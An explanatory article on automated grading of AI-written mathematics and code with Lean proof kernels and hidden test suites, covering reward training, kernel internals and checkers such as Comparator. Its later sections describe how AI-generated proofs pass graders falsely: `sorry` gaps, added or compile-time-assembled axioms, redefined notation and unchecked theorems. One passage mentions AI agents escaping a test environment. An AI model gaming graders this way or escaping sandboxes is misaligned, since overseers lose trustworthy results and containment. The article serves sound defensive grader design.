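# Grading AI solutions to mathematical and coding problems with formal proof checkers and hidden test suites

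## What a grader has to decide

Automated grading of mathematics and code uses computer programs instead of human readers to decide whether an AI system's answer to a problem is right. There are two main ways to do it. If the answer is a proof written in a formal language, a small program called a kernel can check every step. Kernels are part of proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq, the software in which people, and now AI systems, write formal statements and proofs. If the answer is a program, the grader can run it against a hidden test suite, a set of inputs and expected outputs that the program's author has not seen. Test suites usually run inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what untrusted code can reach.

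The candidate is the proof or program that the AI system submits. The specification states, in words or in a formal language, what a correct answer must satisfy. The grader checks the candidate against the specification and returns a verdict, nearly always accept or reject. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, separate the claim a person has in mind from the artefact that a tool processes, and point out that the verdict applies only to the artefact. If an AI system mistranslated a theorem into Lean, the kernel can correctly accept the proof even though the original theorem remains unproved.

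A grader can pass a wrong candidate, which is a false accept, or fail a correct one, which is a false reject. Machine-learning researchers mostly call these "false positives" and "false negatives", as in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). What counts as an error depends on what the designer meant to measure. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the example of a correct final answer that rests on flawed reasoning. Passing it is a false accept only if the reasoning matters as well as the answer.

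### Scores and rewards

A benchmark score is the share of tasks on which the grader accepted the model's candidate, so each false accept raises the score and each false reject lowers it. There are now too many solutions for human referees to grade. In October 2026 OpenAI released a repository of 719 AI-written mathematics manuscripts. Eigner and colleagues report that, according to the repository, about 42% of the top-line results have Lean formalisations. For the rest, readers have the text and OpenAI's warning that some of these results could have issues.

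Verdicts also train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the grader's verdict on an answer becomes the reward for writing it. Gupta and Joshi trace the name to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and the popularity of the method to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The model writes several answers to one problem, say $G$ of them, and the grader gives each a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. An algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

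$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G) + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight programs and the grader accepts two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two accepted programs each get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six each get −0.58. If one of the accepted programs is wrong, it still gets +1.73, because the formula uses only the grader's verdicts. If the grader rejects a correct program, that program gets −0.58 and training pushes the model away from it. If all eight programs get the same verdict, every advantage $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

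Researchers sometimes choose a training method to suit the errors they expect from the grader. Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, trained a model to write programs in Verus, a system for proving that Rust programs meet a formal specification. They describe the Verus verifier as sound (it accepts only programs that meet their specification) but not complete (it can fail to verify a correct program). An algorithm like GRPO would have penalized the model for correct programs that the verifier rejected. They therefore fine-tuned the model only on accepted solutions, so the only effect of a false reject is one fewer training example.

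### Why an answer key is a different thing

In much of the work on language models and mathematics, the grader extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with a key, without using a kernel or tests. This takes little computation, and most of the difficulty lies in notation. "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number, but a program that compares strings will treat them as different. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used answer checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the key.

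A language model can match the answer to the key instead. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) uses one, with instructions to accept any algebraically or notationally equivalent form and to mark a wrong selected answer as wrong even if the response contains a correct argument elsewhere. Key matching also ignores the argument when the answer is right, so a lucky guess earns full marks.

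An answer key works only when the answer is short and already known. A proof has no final number to look up, and two correct programs for the same task may have no lines in common. Proof checkers avoid this problem by examining the proof itself, and test suites do so by examining how the program behaves.

### A worked example: the integer square root

The integer square root of $n$ is the largest whole number $r$ with $r^2 \le n$. For 15 it is 3, and for 16 it is 4. The documentation for `isqrt` in Python's *math* module uses this definition, as does Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics for Lean, for positive integers. A formal definition also needs a convention for negative integers, which the English one lacks, and Mathlib sets the value to 0. The obvious program takes the ordinary square root and drops the fractional part, which in Python is `int(math.sqrt(n))`.

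A number $r$ is the largest one whose square is at most $n$ exactly when $r^2 \le n$ and $(r+1)^2 > n$. In Lean, with `isqrt` standing for the candidate, the specification is therefore:

```lean
theorem isqrt_correct (n : Nat) :
    isqrt n * isqrt n ≤ n ∧ n < (isqrt n + 1) * (isqrt n + 1)
```

A short test suite for the same task, in Python:

```python
assert isqrt(0) == 0
assert isqrt(15) == 3
assert isqrt(16) == 4
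assert isqrt(17) == 4
assert isqrt(10**12 - 1) == 999999
assert isqrt(10**12) == 1000000
```

The program `int(math.sqrt(n))` passes all six tests, including the ones at the edge of a perfect square. It is correct for every $n$ from 0 to 4503599761588223, but at $n = 4503599761588224$ it returns 67108865 instead of 67108864.

Sakharin (2025) works through this failure in *isqrt*, a proposal to add an exact integer square root to C++. Computers store ordinary fractions as "doubles", 64-bit numbers with about 53 binary digits of precision. The failing input is $2^{52} + 2^{27}$, one less than $67108865^2$, and its true square root is 67108864.9999999925…. No double has that value. The two nearest are $67108865 - 2^{-26}$, about $7.4505807 \times 10^{-9}$ away, and 67108865, about $7.4505805 \times 10^{-9}$ away. The square root function correctly returns the nearer one, 67108865, so `int` has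 no fraction to drop and the result is 1 too large.

The same arithmetic explains why small inputs are safe. If $n$ is one less than a square $m^2$, its root lies about $1/(2m)$ below $m$. As $m$ grows, that distance shrinks, while the gap between neighbouring doubles widens. The root rounds up to $m$ once $1/(2m)$ is less than half the gap. Between $2^{26}$ and $2^{27}$ the gap is $2^{-26}$, so this first happens just after $m = 2^{26} = 67108864$. Sakharin's four smallest failing inputs are indeed one less than the squares of 67108865, 67108866, 67108867 and 67108868.

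In a 2017 thread on the Python mailing list, Steve D'Aprano claimed that the floating-point version is exact for all $n$ up to $2^{53}$, adding in a footnote that he had only proved this, not tested it. Angelico (2017), in *Challenge*, replied with the counterexample 4503599761588224, which is only about half of $2^{53}$. Angelico had found it with a short loop that tried perfect squares and their immediate neighbours, starting from the square of $2^{26}$, and the failure appeared at the second square. A working kernel would have rejected D'Aprano's informal proof, but the proof had persuaded him of something false. The test refuted it almost immediately because it targeted numbers next to perfect squares, which a random choice is very unlikely to hit.

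Expected outputs can be wrong as well. Roh, in *Integer.sqrt produces wrong results even on input <= 1e18*, reported a fault in Ruby's integer square root after looking at the contest site AtCoder's verdicts on a Python submission and a Ruby one. Endoh (2025), replying to the report, thought a Ruby bug most likely but could not yet rule out a Python bug, because AtCoder might have used Python to generate its answers. Ruby's developers later fixed their function. Until somebody finds the input that caused the failure, a failed test shows only that two outputs disagree, and the candidate's may be the right one.

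An answer checker could miss the error. The audit that Gupta and Joshi cite found a checking routine that accepts answers off by one whenever the key is 10,000 or larger, and 67108865 is off by one. The formal specification would also be too weak without its second half, `n < (isqrt n + 1) * (isqrt n + 1)`, because a program that always returns 0 would then satisfy it.

### One witness or every case

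Logicians have standard terms for the difference between the Lean theorem and the six tests, and Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, apply them to AI systems that propose candidates and programs that check them. The terms describe two kinds of statement about a check that a computer can always finish. An existential statement, written Σ₁ ("sigma one"), has the form "there is some $w$ that passes the check". A universal statement, written Π₁ ("pi one"), has the form "every $w$ passes the check". Running the check on one $w$ that passes, called a witness, establishes an existential statement. A single counterexample refutes a universal statement, but no finite list of successes establishes one if there are infinitely many cases.

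The claim that a statement has a proof in Lean is existential, so one proof accepted by Lean's kernel establishes it, assuming the kernel works as intended. The claim that a program is correct on every input is universal, and each test covers only one input. Even six million tests would show only that the program is correct on the inputs they cover.

If a test harness stops a program after a fixed time, the claim that the program is correct on every input is a Π₁ statement, because a grader can check any single input by running the program and waiting. For example, it can check that the program returns 3 on input 15 within two seconds. With no limit, correctness would mean that for every input there is some number of steps after which the right output appears, and a statement of the form "for every … there is …" is one level higher in the logicians' classification.

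Real inputs are often finite, so in principle trying them all would settle the question. If $n$ must fit in 64 bits, there are $2^{64}$ possible inputs, and checking the square root on all of them would take about 585 years at a billion inputs per second. Kang and Kim, who discuss the states of a machine rather than the inputs of a function, count an exhaustive check as a proof because it leaves nothing out, but they add that nobody can carry one out for real systems. A partial search does not count as a proof. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark that grades software fixes with both tests and machine-checked proofs, includes a directed search for inputs on which an accepted fix misbehaves, and its description of the graders states that finding none does not establish correctness.

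A universal claim can still be proved, because a finite proof can establish a statement about infinitely many cases, such as `isqrt_correct`. Python's exact `isqrt` is an example. The algorithm improves an estimate $a$ over a number of rounds fixed in advance. In the notes to the code, Dickinson sketches why the bounds $(a-1)^2 < n' < (a+1)^2$ hold after every round, where $n'$ is $n$ without some of its last binary digits. After the final round $n' = n$, so the answer must be $a$ or $a-1$, and one comparison decides between them. The bounds hold at the start and each round preserves them, so with the final comparison they guarantee a correct result for every $n$, without anyone having to run the program. Kang and Kim describe this pattern, called an invariant, as the usual form of a proof that a program never misbehaves. Dickinson also points to a computer-verified Lean proof of an equivalent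 algorithm, and *Formal Verification of a State-of-the-Art Integer Square Root* gives a machine-checked proof for the 64-bit routine in GMP, a widely used arithmetic library.

Most of the logic in Kang and Kim's paper is textbook material, and they list it as such in their conclusion. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every machine, whether it will halt, and Alonzo Church proved that no program can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof. Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

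Their own contributions are more open to argument. They call a statement "assured" only when a derivation of it is available, and they recognize no degrees of assurance. The definition is clean, but it treats a program that has passed a million varied tests the same as one that has passed six when judging how each will handle its next input. Anyone choosing between the two programs will want a graded notion of evidence, which the definition doesn't provide.

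They also prove that if an AI system searching for proofs gives up after some computable number of attempts, it will miss infinitely many statements that do have proofs, however good it is at suggesting candidates. This follows quickly from Church's theorem that no program can decide which statements have proofs. If the system missed only finitely many, a programmer could list them in a table, and the search plus the table would be such a program. For grading, this means that a model's failure to find a proof is no evidence that the statement is false.

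Kang and Kim also give their own interpretation of two events in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The mathematics manuscripts appeared in October. Kang and Kim treat both events as successful searches for a witness, an exploit in July and proofs in October, and say the events differed in what people wanted. The defenders in July were relying on the universal statement that no way out existed, and their only evidence for it was a record of passed tests.

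Finally, they name four things that a proof of safety depends on but does not establish. The checker must accept only valid proofs, the underlying theory must be consistent, the formal definitions must mean what people take them to mean, and the deployed system must match its mathematical model. The square root illustrates the last point, because the Lean proof that Dickinson cites is about an equivalent recursive algorithm, while Python runs C code.

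## How a proof kernel checks a proof

An AI system that proves a theorem in Lean 4, the current version of Lean, usually submits a script of tactics. A tactic is a command that does part of a proof, such as setting up an induction or simplifying an equation. According to the Lean reference manual, a parser first turns the script into a syntax tree. A program called the elaborator then runs the tactics, fills in the details that the author left out, and produces a proof term, which is a single expression in a small core language that contains the entire proof. The kernel checks this term and never receives the script.

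Lean processes a file one command at a time, so when a theorem reaches the kernel, the kernel has normally already checked every definition and lemma the theorem uses.

### Propositions as types

Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 3 has type `Nat` (the natural numbers), and a function that doubles a number has type `Nat → Nat`. Lean also treats each proposition as a type, and a proof of the proposition is an object of that type. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof of "for all n, P(n)" is a function that takes a number n and returns a proof of P(n). The proposition `False` is a type with no objects. To check whether an expression proves a theorem, the kernel therefore only has to check whether the expression has the theorem's statement as its type, which is called type checking.

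*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, contains a theorem small enough to follow all the way through. Here is a lightly rewritten version with a tactic proof:

```lean
def plusOne (k : Nat) : Nat := k + 1

theorem plusOne_is_succ : ∀ n : Nat, plusOne n = Nat.succ n := by
  intro n
  rfl
```

`Nat.succ n` is the successor of n, the next number after it. The tactic `intro n` fixes an arbitrary n, and `rfl`, short for reflexivity, proves an equation whose two sides compute to the same thing. From these two lines the elaborator builds the proof term:

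```lean
fun (n : Nat) => @Eq.refl Nat (plusOne n)
```

This is a function that takes n and returns a proof. `Eq.refl` is the basic proof that a thing equals itself. The kernel now does the following:

1. It checks that the theorem's statement is a type, that the statement has no undefined variables, and that the name is new.
2. It starts to infer the type of the proof term. The term is a function, so the kernel replaces n with a fresh variable of type `Nat` and looks at the body.
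3. `Eq.refl` takes a type α and an object a of that type, and proves a = a. The kernel checks that `Nat` is a type. It looks up `plusOne`, finds the type `Nat → Nat`, and concludes that `plusOne n` has type `Nat`. The body therefore proves `plusOne n = plusOne n`.
4. It puts the "for all" back. The whole term proves `∀ n : Nat, plusOne n = plusOne n`.
5. It compares this with the claim, `∀ n : Nat, plusOne n = Nat.succ n`. Only the right-hand sides differ. The kernel replaces `plusOne` with its definition, the function that takes k to k + 1, which gives `(fun k => k + 1) n`, then substitutes n for k to get `n + 1`, and finally computes the addition to get `Nat.succ n`. The two sides now match and the kernel accepts the theorem.

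If the theorem had been `plusOne n = n`, the kernel would have ended up comparing `Nat.succ n` with `n`. No rule makes those equal, so it would have rejected the proof. The `rfl` tactic would normally have failed first, because it makes a similar comparison, but the kernel does not rely on the tactic's check.

### Inferring types

The core language has ten kinds of expression, and the kernel has an inference rule for nearly every one. In a long proof, the kernel mostly uses the rule for applying a function to an argument. It infers the function's type, checks that the argument has the type the function expects, and returns the function's output type with the argument substituted in. Using a lemma is also function application. If a lemma requires a proof that p is prime and the term supplies a proof that p is odd, the types do not match and the kernel stops with an error.

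Types also have types. `Nat` belongs to `Type 0`, which belongs to `Type 1`, and so on in an infinite sequence. `Type 0`, `Type 1` and the rest are called universes. If a universe could belong to itself, the logic would allow a contradiction similar to Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. Propositions belong to a separate universe, `Prop`, which is below `Type 0`.

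### Deciding equality by computation

Two expressions are definitionally equal if Lean's built-in rules make them the same, as with `plusOne n` and `Nat.succ n`. Most of the rules are computation steps, such as unfolding a definition or substituting an argument into a function. Another rule, proof irrelevance, makes any two proofs of the same proposition equal.

Many true equations are not definitional. Lean computes `a + b` by recursion on `b`, so `n + 1` reduces to `Nat.succ n`. In `1 + n` the second number is a variable, so the computation cannot start. The equation `1 + n = Nat.succ n` is true for every `n`, but proving it requires induction.

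A kernel that computed everything in full would be too slow for real mathematics, so Lean's kernel unfolds definitions only as needed. When comparing two expressions, it starts with the one that rests on more layers of definitions. Natural numbers are defined as repeated applications of `Nat.succ` to zero, and the square of 67108865 from the square-root example would need about 4.5 quadrillion of them. The kernel instead stores such numbers in binary and uses ordinary computer arithmetic. This makes the arithmetic code part of the trusted code, the software that must work correctly for the verdict to be believed.

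No program can decide definitional equality in every case. Broekhoff (2025), in *Don't trust, verify*, gives a proof using the halting problem from the previous section. The proof defines a function f for a Turing machine M. If M is still running after n steps, f(n) calls f(n+1), and otherwise it returns a fixed value. Lean would normally reject f because it might run forever. But a theorem can start from a false assumption, and Lean's rules allow f under the assumption that no infinite sequence of natural numbers keeps increasing. Then f(0) is definitionally equal to the fixed value exactly when M halts, so a program that could decide every such equality could also decide whether any given machine halts.

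The kernel's algorithm for comparing expressions misses some equalities. Broekhoff gives three expressions where the kernel accepts that the first equals the second and the second equals the third, but not that the first equals the third. The kernel would wrongly reject a correct proof that needs the missing equality, though the proof's author could get it accepted by spelling out the middle step. The comparison can also run forever. According to the Lean manual, missed equalities are exceedingly rare, and the only known cases of endless computation are in code written to provoke it. A grader is much more likely to meet a correct proof that takes longer to check than the time limit allows.

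### Inductive types and recursors

An inductive type is a type that its author defines by listing the ways to build its objects, called constructors. Lean defines the natural numbers like this:

```lean
inductive Nat where
  | zero : Nat
  | succ : Nat → Nat
```

From the definition Lean derives a recursor, a function for using objects of the type. The one for `Nat` is:

```lean
Nat.rec : {motive : Nat → Sort u} → motive 0 →
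  ((n : Nat) → motive n → motive (n + 1)) → (t : Nat) → motive t
```

The `motive` gives, for each number, the type of result wanted. The user supplies a result for 0 and a way to get from the result for n to the result for n + 1, and the recursor returns a result for any number t. If the results are proofs, this is mathematical induction. If they are numbers, it is a recursive function. Two computation rules come with it, where z is the result for 0 and s is the step:

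$$\text{rec}(z, s, 0) \equiv z \qquad\qquad \text{rec}(z, s, n+1) \equiv s(n, \text{rec}(z, s, n))$$

Lean programmers usually write functions that call themselves instead of writing recursors directly. The elaborator translates these functions into recursors or other constructions that the kernel can check, and the translation also shows that each function terminates. Without the termination requirement, someone could define a function with f(n) = f(n) + 1 and subtract f(n) from both sides to prove 0 = 1.

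The kernel has to check each new inductive type, because a bad one can make the whole logic contradictory:

```lean
inductive Bad where
  | mk : (Bad → False) → Bad
```

An object of type `Bad` would contain a proof that `Bad` has no objects. Let `f` be the function that takes `mk g` and returns `g (mk g)`. This function turns any object of `Bad` into a proof of `False`, so `mk f` is an object of `Bad`, and `f (mk f)` proves `False`. The kernel blocks this by rejecting any constructor that takes an argument whose type has the new type to the left of an arrow. It also checks that each constructor returns the type being defined and that the constructor's arguments are not in too high a universe.

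### The three standard axioms

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three:

- `propext` (propositional extensionality) makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. A proof can then replace one with the other anywhere.
- `Quot.sound` is for quotients, types in which a mathematician wants to treat related objects as the same. For clock arithmetic, one relates 1 to 13, and the axiom makes them equal in the new type. It also yields a proof that two functions are equal if they agree on every input.
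- `Classical.choice` picks an object from any type that has at least one, without giving a way to find it. Together with the other two, it yields the law of excluded middle, by which every proposition is either true or false.

The kernel accepts any axiom whose statement is well formed, even one that asserts `False`, so a grader has to check separately which axioms a proof used.

### Any search, one small checker

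A proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if it produces proof terms in a small core language, even if it uses complicated procedures to find them. *Type Checking in Lean 4* quotes this version of the criterion from a textbook by Adam Chlipala. A reader then has to trust the program that checks the term, but not the search that found it. A bug in a tactic can make Lean miss a proof, but according to the Lean manual it does not threaten soundness, because the kernel still checks the resulting term. For the same reason, mistakes by a language model that writes the tactics do not threaten soundness either.

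Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, relied on this at scale. They took 4,694 simple algebraic laws and asked, for each of the 22,028,942 ordered pairs of different laws, whether the first implies the second. Volunteers wrote some proofs by hand, and others came from automated theorem provers and brute-force searches for counterexamples. Moderators could not have reviewed that many results, so every contribution had to pass Lean. Because A implies C whenever A implies B and B implies C, only 10,657 of the roughly 8.2 million true implications needed a direct proof. The hardest refutation took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

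### Other designs

Rocq, formerly called Coq, also keeps proof terms and has a kernel to check them, but it treats recursion differently from Lean. Rocq's core language includes recursive functions, so the kernel needs a guard checker to ensure that each one terminates. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, reports that the guard checker has caused soundness bugs. Lean doesn't need one, but it has to generate correct recursors, which gets complicated when several types refer to each other or when a type contains lists of itself. Carneiro thinks it is too early to say which approach is simpler.

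HOL Light and Isabelle follow the design of LCF, a theorem prover that Robin Milner and colleagues built in the 1970s. In these systems a theorem is an object of a protected data type, and only the kernel's functions can create one. HOL Light has ten basic inference functions. One takes an expression t and returns the theorem t = t. Another takes the theorems a = b and b = c and returns a = c. A tactic can run any code, but it can obtain a theorem only by calling the kernel's functions.

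An LCF system can discard each step right after making it, which saves memory. But this normally leaves no proof for a second program to check, although Isabelle can record proof terms on request. The design also adds the programming language to the trusted code, because the language's type system stops other code from forging a theorem.

The program verifiers Dafny and Verus instead translate a program and its specification into logical formulas and pass these to an automatic solver, usually Z3. The solver looks for a case in which the program violates the specification, and the program passes if the solver establishes that none exists. The programmer writes far less proof this way, but the solver does not normally output a proof that a small program could recheck, so a bug in the solver or the translation can lead directly to a false accept. Z3 is also far larger than any of the kernels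 described above.

### Proofs about Lean itself

A kernel can follow its rules correctly and still accept a proof of `False` if the rules contradict each other. In a 2019 master's thesis, Carneiro proved that Lean's rules are consistent if a slightly extended version of ordinary set theory is. Carneiro's proof translates every type into a set. A true proposition becomes a set with one element and a false one becomes the empty set, so a Lean proof of `False` would be an element of the empty set.

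The translation needs very large sets to represent Lean's hierarchy of universes. Carneiro assumed the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) and that, for every natural number n, there are n inaccessible cardinals. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that the sets below it satisfy all the axioms of ZFC. Set theorists regard Carneiro's added assumption as fairly weak for its kind. No weaker one would do, because Lean can construct models of ZFC with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. Some assumption is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency.

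Lean 4 added features to the kernel, and Carneiro wrote in 2024 that the thesis's soundness proof no longer applies to it directly. He had also found an error in the thesis's proof of unique typing, which states that any two types of the same expression are definitionally equal. The proof sorted typing arguments into numbered levels and assumed that substituting an expression from level j into one from level i gives a result at level max(i, j), but the level can be as high as i + j. The consistency result still holds because another proof of it avoids unique typing. Carneiro still believes unique typing is true, and he needs some form of it to prove that the kernel's algorithms are correct.

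Lean4Lean is about those algorithms. Lean's official kernel is a C++ program, and Carneiro rewrote it in Lean, where he could prove theorems about the code. In his test, the new checker took 58.79 minutes to check all of Mathlib, compared with 44.54 for the C++ kernel. The two programs do nearly the same things in the same order, so a proof about one is good evidence about the other. This similarity also makes Lean4Lean less useful as an independent check, since it reproduces most of the oddities and bugs that Carneiro found in the original.

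The aim is to prove that the checker accepts only what Lean's rules allow. If it infers the type α for a well-formed expression e, the rules must give e that type, and if it returns "equal" for two expressions, they must be definitionally equal. By December 2024, Carneiro had written down the core typing rules and proved their basic properties, but had done little on the theory of inductive types. The version of his *Lean4Lean* in the TYPES 2025 proceedings includes correctness proofs for parts of the kernel. Work on these proofs had already exposed one soundness bug, which has since been fixed.

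By his POPL 2026 talk, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, Carneiro had verified large parts of the checker, but some problems in the theory were still open. Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists files on the correctness of type inference, computation and equality checking. The project's work on the Church–Rosser property (that different orders of computation can always be brought to the same result) is still in a folder marked experimental. The 2019 argument for unique typing relied on a version of that property.

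## The checks that surround the kernel

Even if Carneiro finishes verifying Lean4Lean, a grader will still have to make sure that the candidate's proof reached the kernel, that it proves the theorem in the task, and that it uses no extra axioms. A tempting shortcut is to accept any file that compiles without errors. But a file can compile even if it does one of these things:

- **It leaves a gap.** Lean users write `sorry` in place of a proof they have not finished. Lean fills the gap with an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can prove anything. It normally prints a warning, but the file still compiles.
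- **It adds an axiom.** A candidate can declare the theorem itself, or `False`, as an axiom and then cite it.
- **It proves a different statement.** Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, a proposal on the Lean community's chat server, gives the example of a file that redefines the plus sign as multiplication. The file can then prove `1 + 0 = 0`, and Lean displays the theorem in exactly those symbols.
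- **It runs code during compilation.** Tactics are programs, and a candidate can define its own. They can add a theorem to the environment (Lean's record of the definitions and theorems it has so far) without sending it to the kernel, or change other files on the computer.

*AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes gaps, unsound axioms and restated theorems as common failures in AI-generated proofs. It also reports a case from FormalQualBench, a benchmark by the company Math Inc. An AI coding agent's submission assembled an axiom declaration from fragments while Lean was processing the file, so a search of the source for "axiom" would have found nothing.

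The Lean Language Reference's chapter *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which mislead the reader or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. This makes sense even if the model doesn't intend to deceive. As Rute points out, a model in training can hit on a bug by trying millions of things at random, and then learn to repeat whatever worked.

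### Four levels of checking

The chapter describes four checks, from the weakest to the strictest.

| Check | What goes in | What it examines | What it protects against | What the user must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue check marks in the editor | The open file | Whether the kernel accepted a proof of this theorem | A gap in this theorem; honest bugs in tactics | The authors of imported libraries, including any axioms they added |
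| Axiom listing (`#print axioms`) | The theorem's name | Every axiom that the theorem and its dependencies use | Gaps and custom axioms anywhere in the dependencies | The honesty of the library authors; the listing command |
| lean4checker | The compiled files | Every stored declaration, which it sends through the kernel again | Theorems that bypassed the kernel; bugs in how Lean tracks the kernel's state | The format of the compiled files; that no code changed the statement's meaning or compromised the computer |
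| Comparator with external checkers | A trusted file with the statement, and the candidate's file | The statement, the axioms and the whole proof | Deliberately malicious proofs; a bug in one checker that another lacks | The trusted file, the sandbox, Comparator itself, Lean's logic, and at least one checker |

All four also depend on the formal statement meaning what its readers think it means, which is the subject of a later section.

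The check marks can appear next to a theorem that relies on an unfinished lemma, because they cover only the theorem's own proof. The axiom listing also covers the theorem's dependencies, so it includes the `sorryAx` behind the lemma. For a sound result, the listing contains at most the three standard axioms from the previous section.

Lean4checker "replays" a proof. It reads the declarations that Lean stored during compilation and adds them again one at a time, and the kernel checks each one. With the `--fresh` option, it also replays the imported libraries. Lean has included the tool as leanchecker since version 4.28.

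Rute's redefined plus sign passes the compiler, the axiom listing and lean4checker, because none of them compares the statement with an independent copy.

### How Comparator grades a candidate

The Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, wrote Comparator to support the AIMO series of AI mathematics competitions. The grader starts by writing a trusted "challenge" file that contains the theorem with `sorry` as its proof. For the integer square root, this file would hold the definition of `isqrt` and the statement of `isqrt_correct`. A short configuration file names the theorems to check and the permitted axioms. According to the tool's documentation, *Comparator*, the program then takes these steps:

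1. It compiles the challenge file in a sandbox. Code that runs during the build can read the file system, but it can write to almost nothing outside the project's build folder.
2. It runs an export program, also in a sandbox, which turns the compiled file into a plain list of declarations and proof terms. Comparator avoids loading compiled files directly, because Lean maps them straight into memory and a specially crafted file could attack the checker.
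3. It compiles and exports the candidate's file in the same way.
4. It compares the statements. Each named theorem must match, and so must every definition that its statement uses. The redefined plus sign fails here.
5. It looks for axioms in the candidate's proof and everything the proof relies on, and rejects any that the grader has not permitted.
6. It replays the candidate's declarations through Lean's kernel. The grader can also have it run nanoda, a separately written checker, so that a soundness bug in one kernel is not enough for a false accept.

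The guarantee holds only if everything the challenge file imports is trustworthy and the grader has not previously compiled the candidate on the same machine, since the candidate's code could have rewritten the challenge file. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical conjectures, meets the second condition by using two isolated containers without network access. The AI system works in one, and Comparator checks the submission in the other with a clean copy of Lean.

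Some tasks require an answer as well as a proof. For example, the challenge may leave a blank for "true" or "false" and require a proof that the conjecture is equivalent to whatever fills it. A candidate could fill in the conjecture itself, making the equivalence trivial to prove. Comparator would accept this, so its documentation tells graders to have a person or another program review every such answer.

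### What a full replay costs

SafeVerify is an older tool that performs many of the same checks. According to its documentation, *SafeVerify*, the tool takes two compiled files, one with the target statements and one with the candidate's proofs. It replays both files, but not their imports, then compares names, statements and definitions and checks the axioms. It does not protect against code that runs while the candidate's file is being compiled, so the documentation suggests compiling in a sandbox.

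AXLE, a cloud service from the company Axiom Math, skips the replay. Its `verify_proof` tool compares the candidate with a separate file of formal statements. It rejects `sorry`, non-standard axioms, changed statements and definitions marked "unsafe", but it does not check that everything in the environment went through the kernel during compilation. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that a candidate can get around the tool by inserting an unchecked theorem into the environment, and they recommend a stricter checker for code from untrusted sources.

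In return, `verify_proof` is much faster. Xin and colleagues ran 1,000 requests from their own customers through all three tools on the same type of machine. The median time was 0.97 seconds for `verify_proof`, 10.1 seconds for SafeVerify and 95.7 seconds for Comparator. Comparator did not finish 62 of the requests within ten minutes.

`verify_proof` and Comparator gave the same verdict on all 938 requests that Comparator finished. This is limited evidence that `verify_proof` avoids false accepts, because both tools rejected 880 of the requests and a false accept could only have shown up among the 58 proofs that `verify_proof` accepted. With no false accepts in those 58 cases, the true rate among accepted proofs could still be about 5%. The sample also came from customers with little reason to attack the checker.

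SafeVerify and `verify_proof` gave different verdicts on 7 requests, and in all 7 SafeVerify wrongly rejected the proof. Lean builds the file's name into the internal names of private lemmas, so SafeVerify could not find the target file's private lemmas in the candidate's file. These false rejects were 0.7% of all requests but 12% of the 58 accepted proofs.

The difference in speed matters most in training. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, trained a model to write Lean proofs with the GRPO algorithm described earlier. In each round the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems, or 8,192 in total. At the throughput that Xin and colleagues measured on one 16-core machine, checking a round would take about 5 hours with `verify_proof`, 21 hours with SafeVerify and more than three and a half days with Comparator. A laboratory can use more machines, but Comparator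 would need about 16 times as many as `verify_proof` to finish in the same time. Chris Bailey raised this objection to Rute's proposal, arguing that a full replay suits high-profile results but not a training loop. Earlier in the same discussion, shortly after Ren and colleagues' model had given participants a reason to worry, SafeVerify's author had argued that nobody could reliably train a prover without a safe checker.

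### The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 episode

DeepSeek announced the model at the end of April 2025. Ren and colleagues reported that it solved 49 of 658 problems on PutnamBench, a benchmark based on a university mathematics competition. They tested it with Lean 4.9.0, a version from the previous year.

The Lean community examined the results in a chat thread titled *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, which Jiang (2025) opened. On 1 May, Wang Jingting noticed that both PutnamBench proofs in the paper's appendix used the tactic `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing of substance. `apply?` searches the library for lemmas that might help and prints suggestions. If it cannot finish the proof, it fills the gap as `sorry` does, and Lean should warn the user.

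In Lean 4.9.0 the warning could disappear. If the proof also left a universe level undetermined, `apply?` suppressed the error messages that should have followed. Lean then reported a successful build without adding the theorem to the environment. Huajian Xin, a co-author of the paper, said in the thread that the previous version's grader had relied on Lean's messages and that V2 probably used the same mechanism. Such a grader would have counted the proof as successful because the messages were missing.

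Participants found three invalid proofs, the two from PutnamBench and one from miniF2F, a benchmark of school-level competition problems. The miniF2F proof was in the validation half, so it did not affect the model's score of 88.9% on the test half. Participants checked the remaining miniF2F proofs for missing theorems and for `sorryAx`, and found no others.

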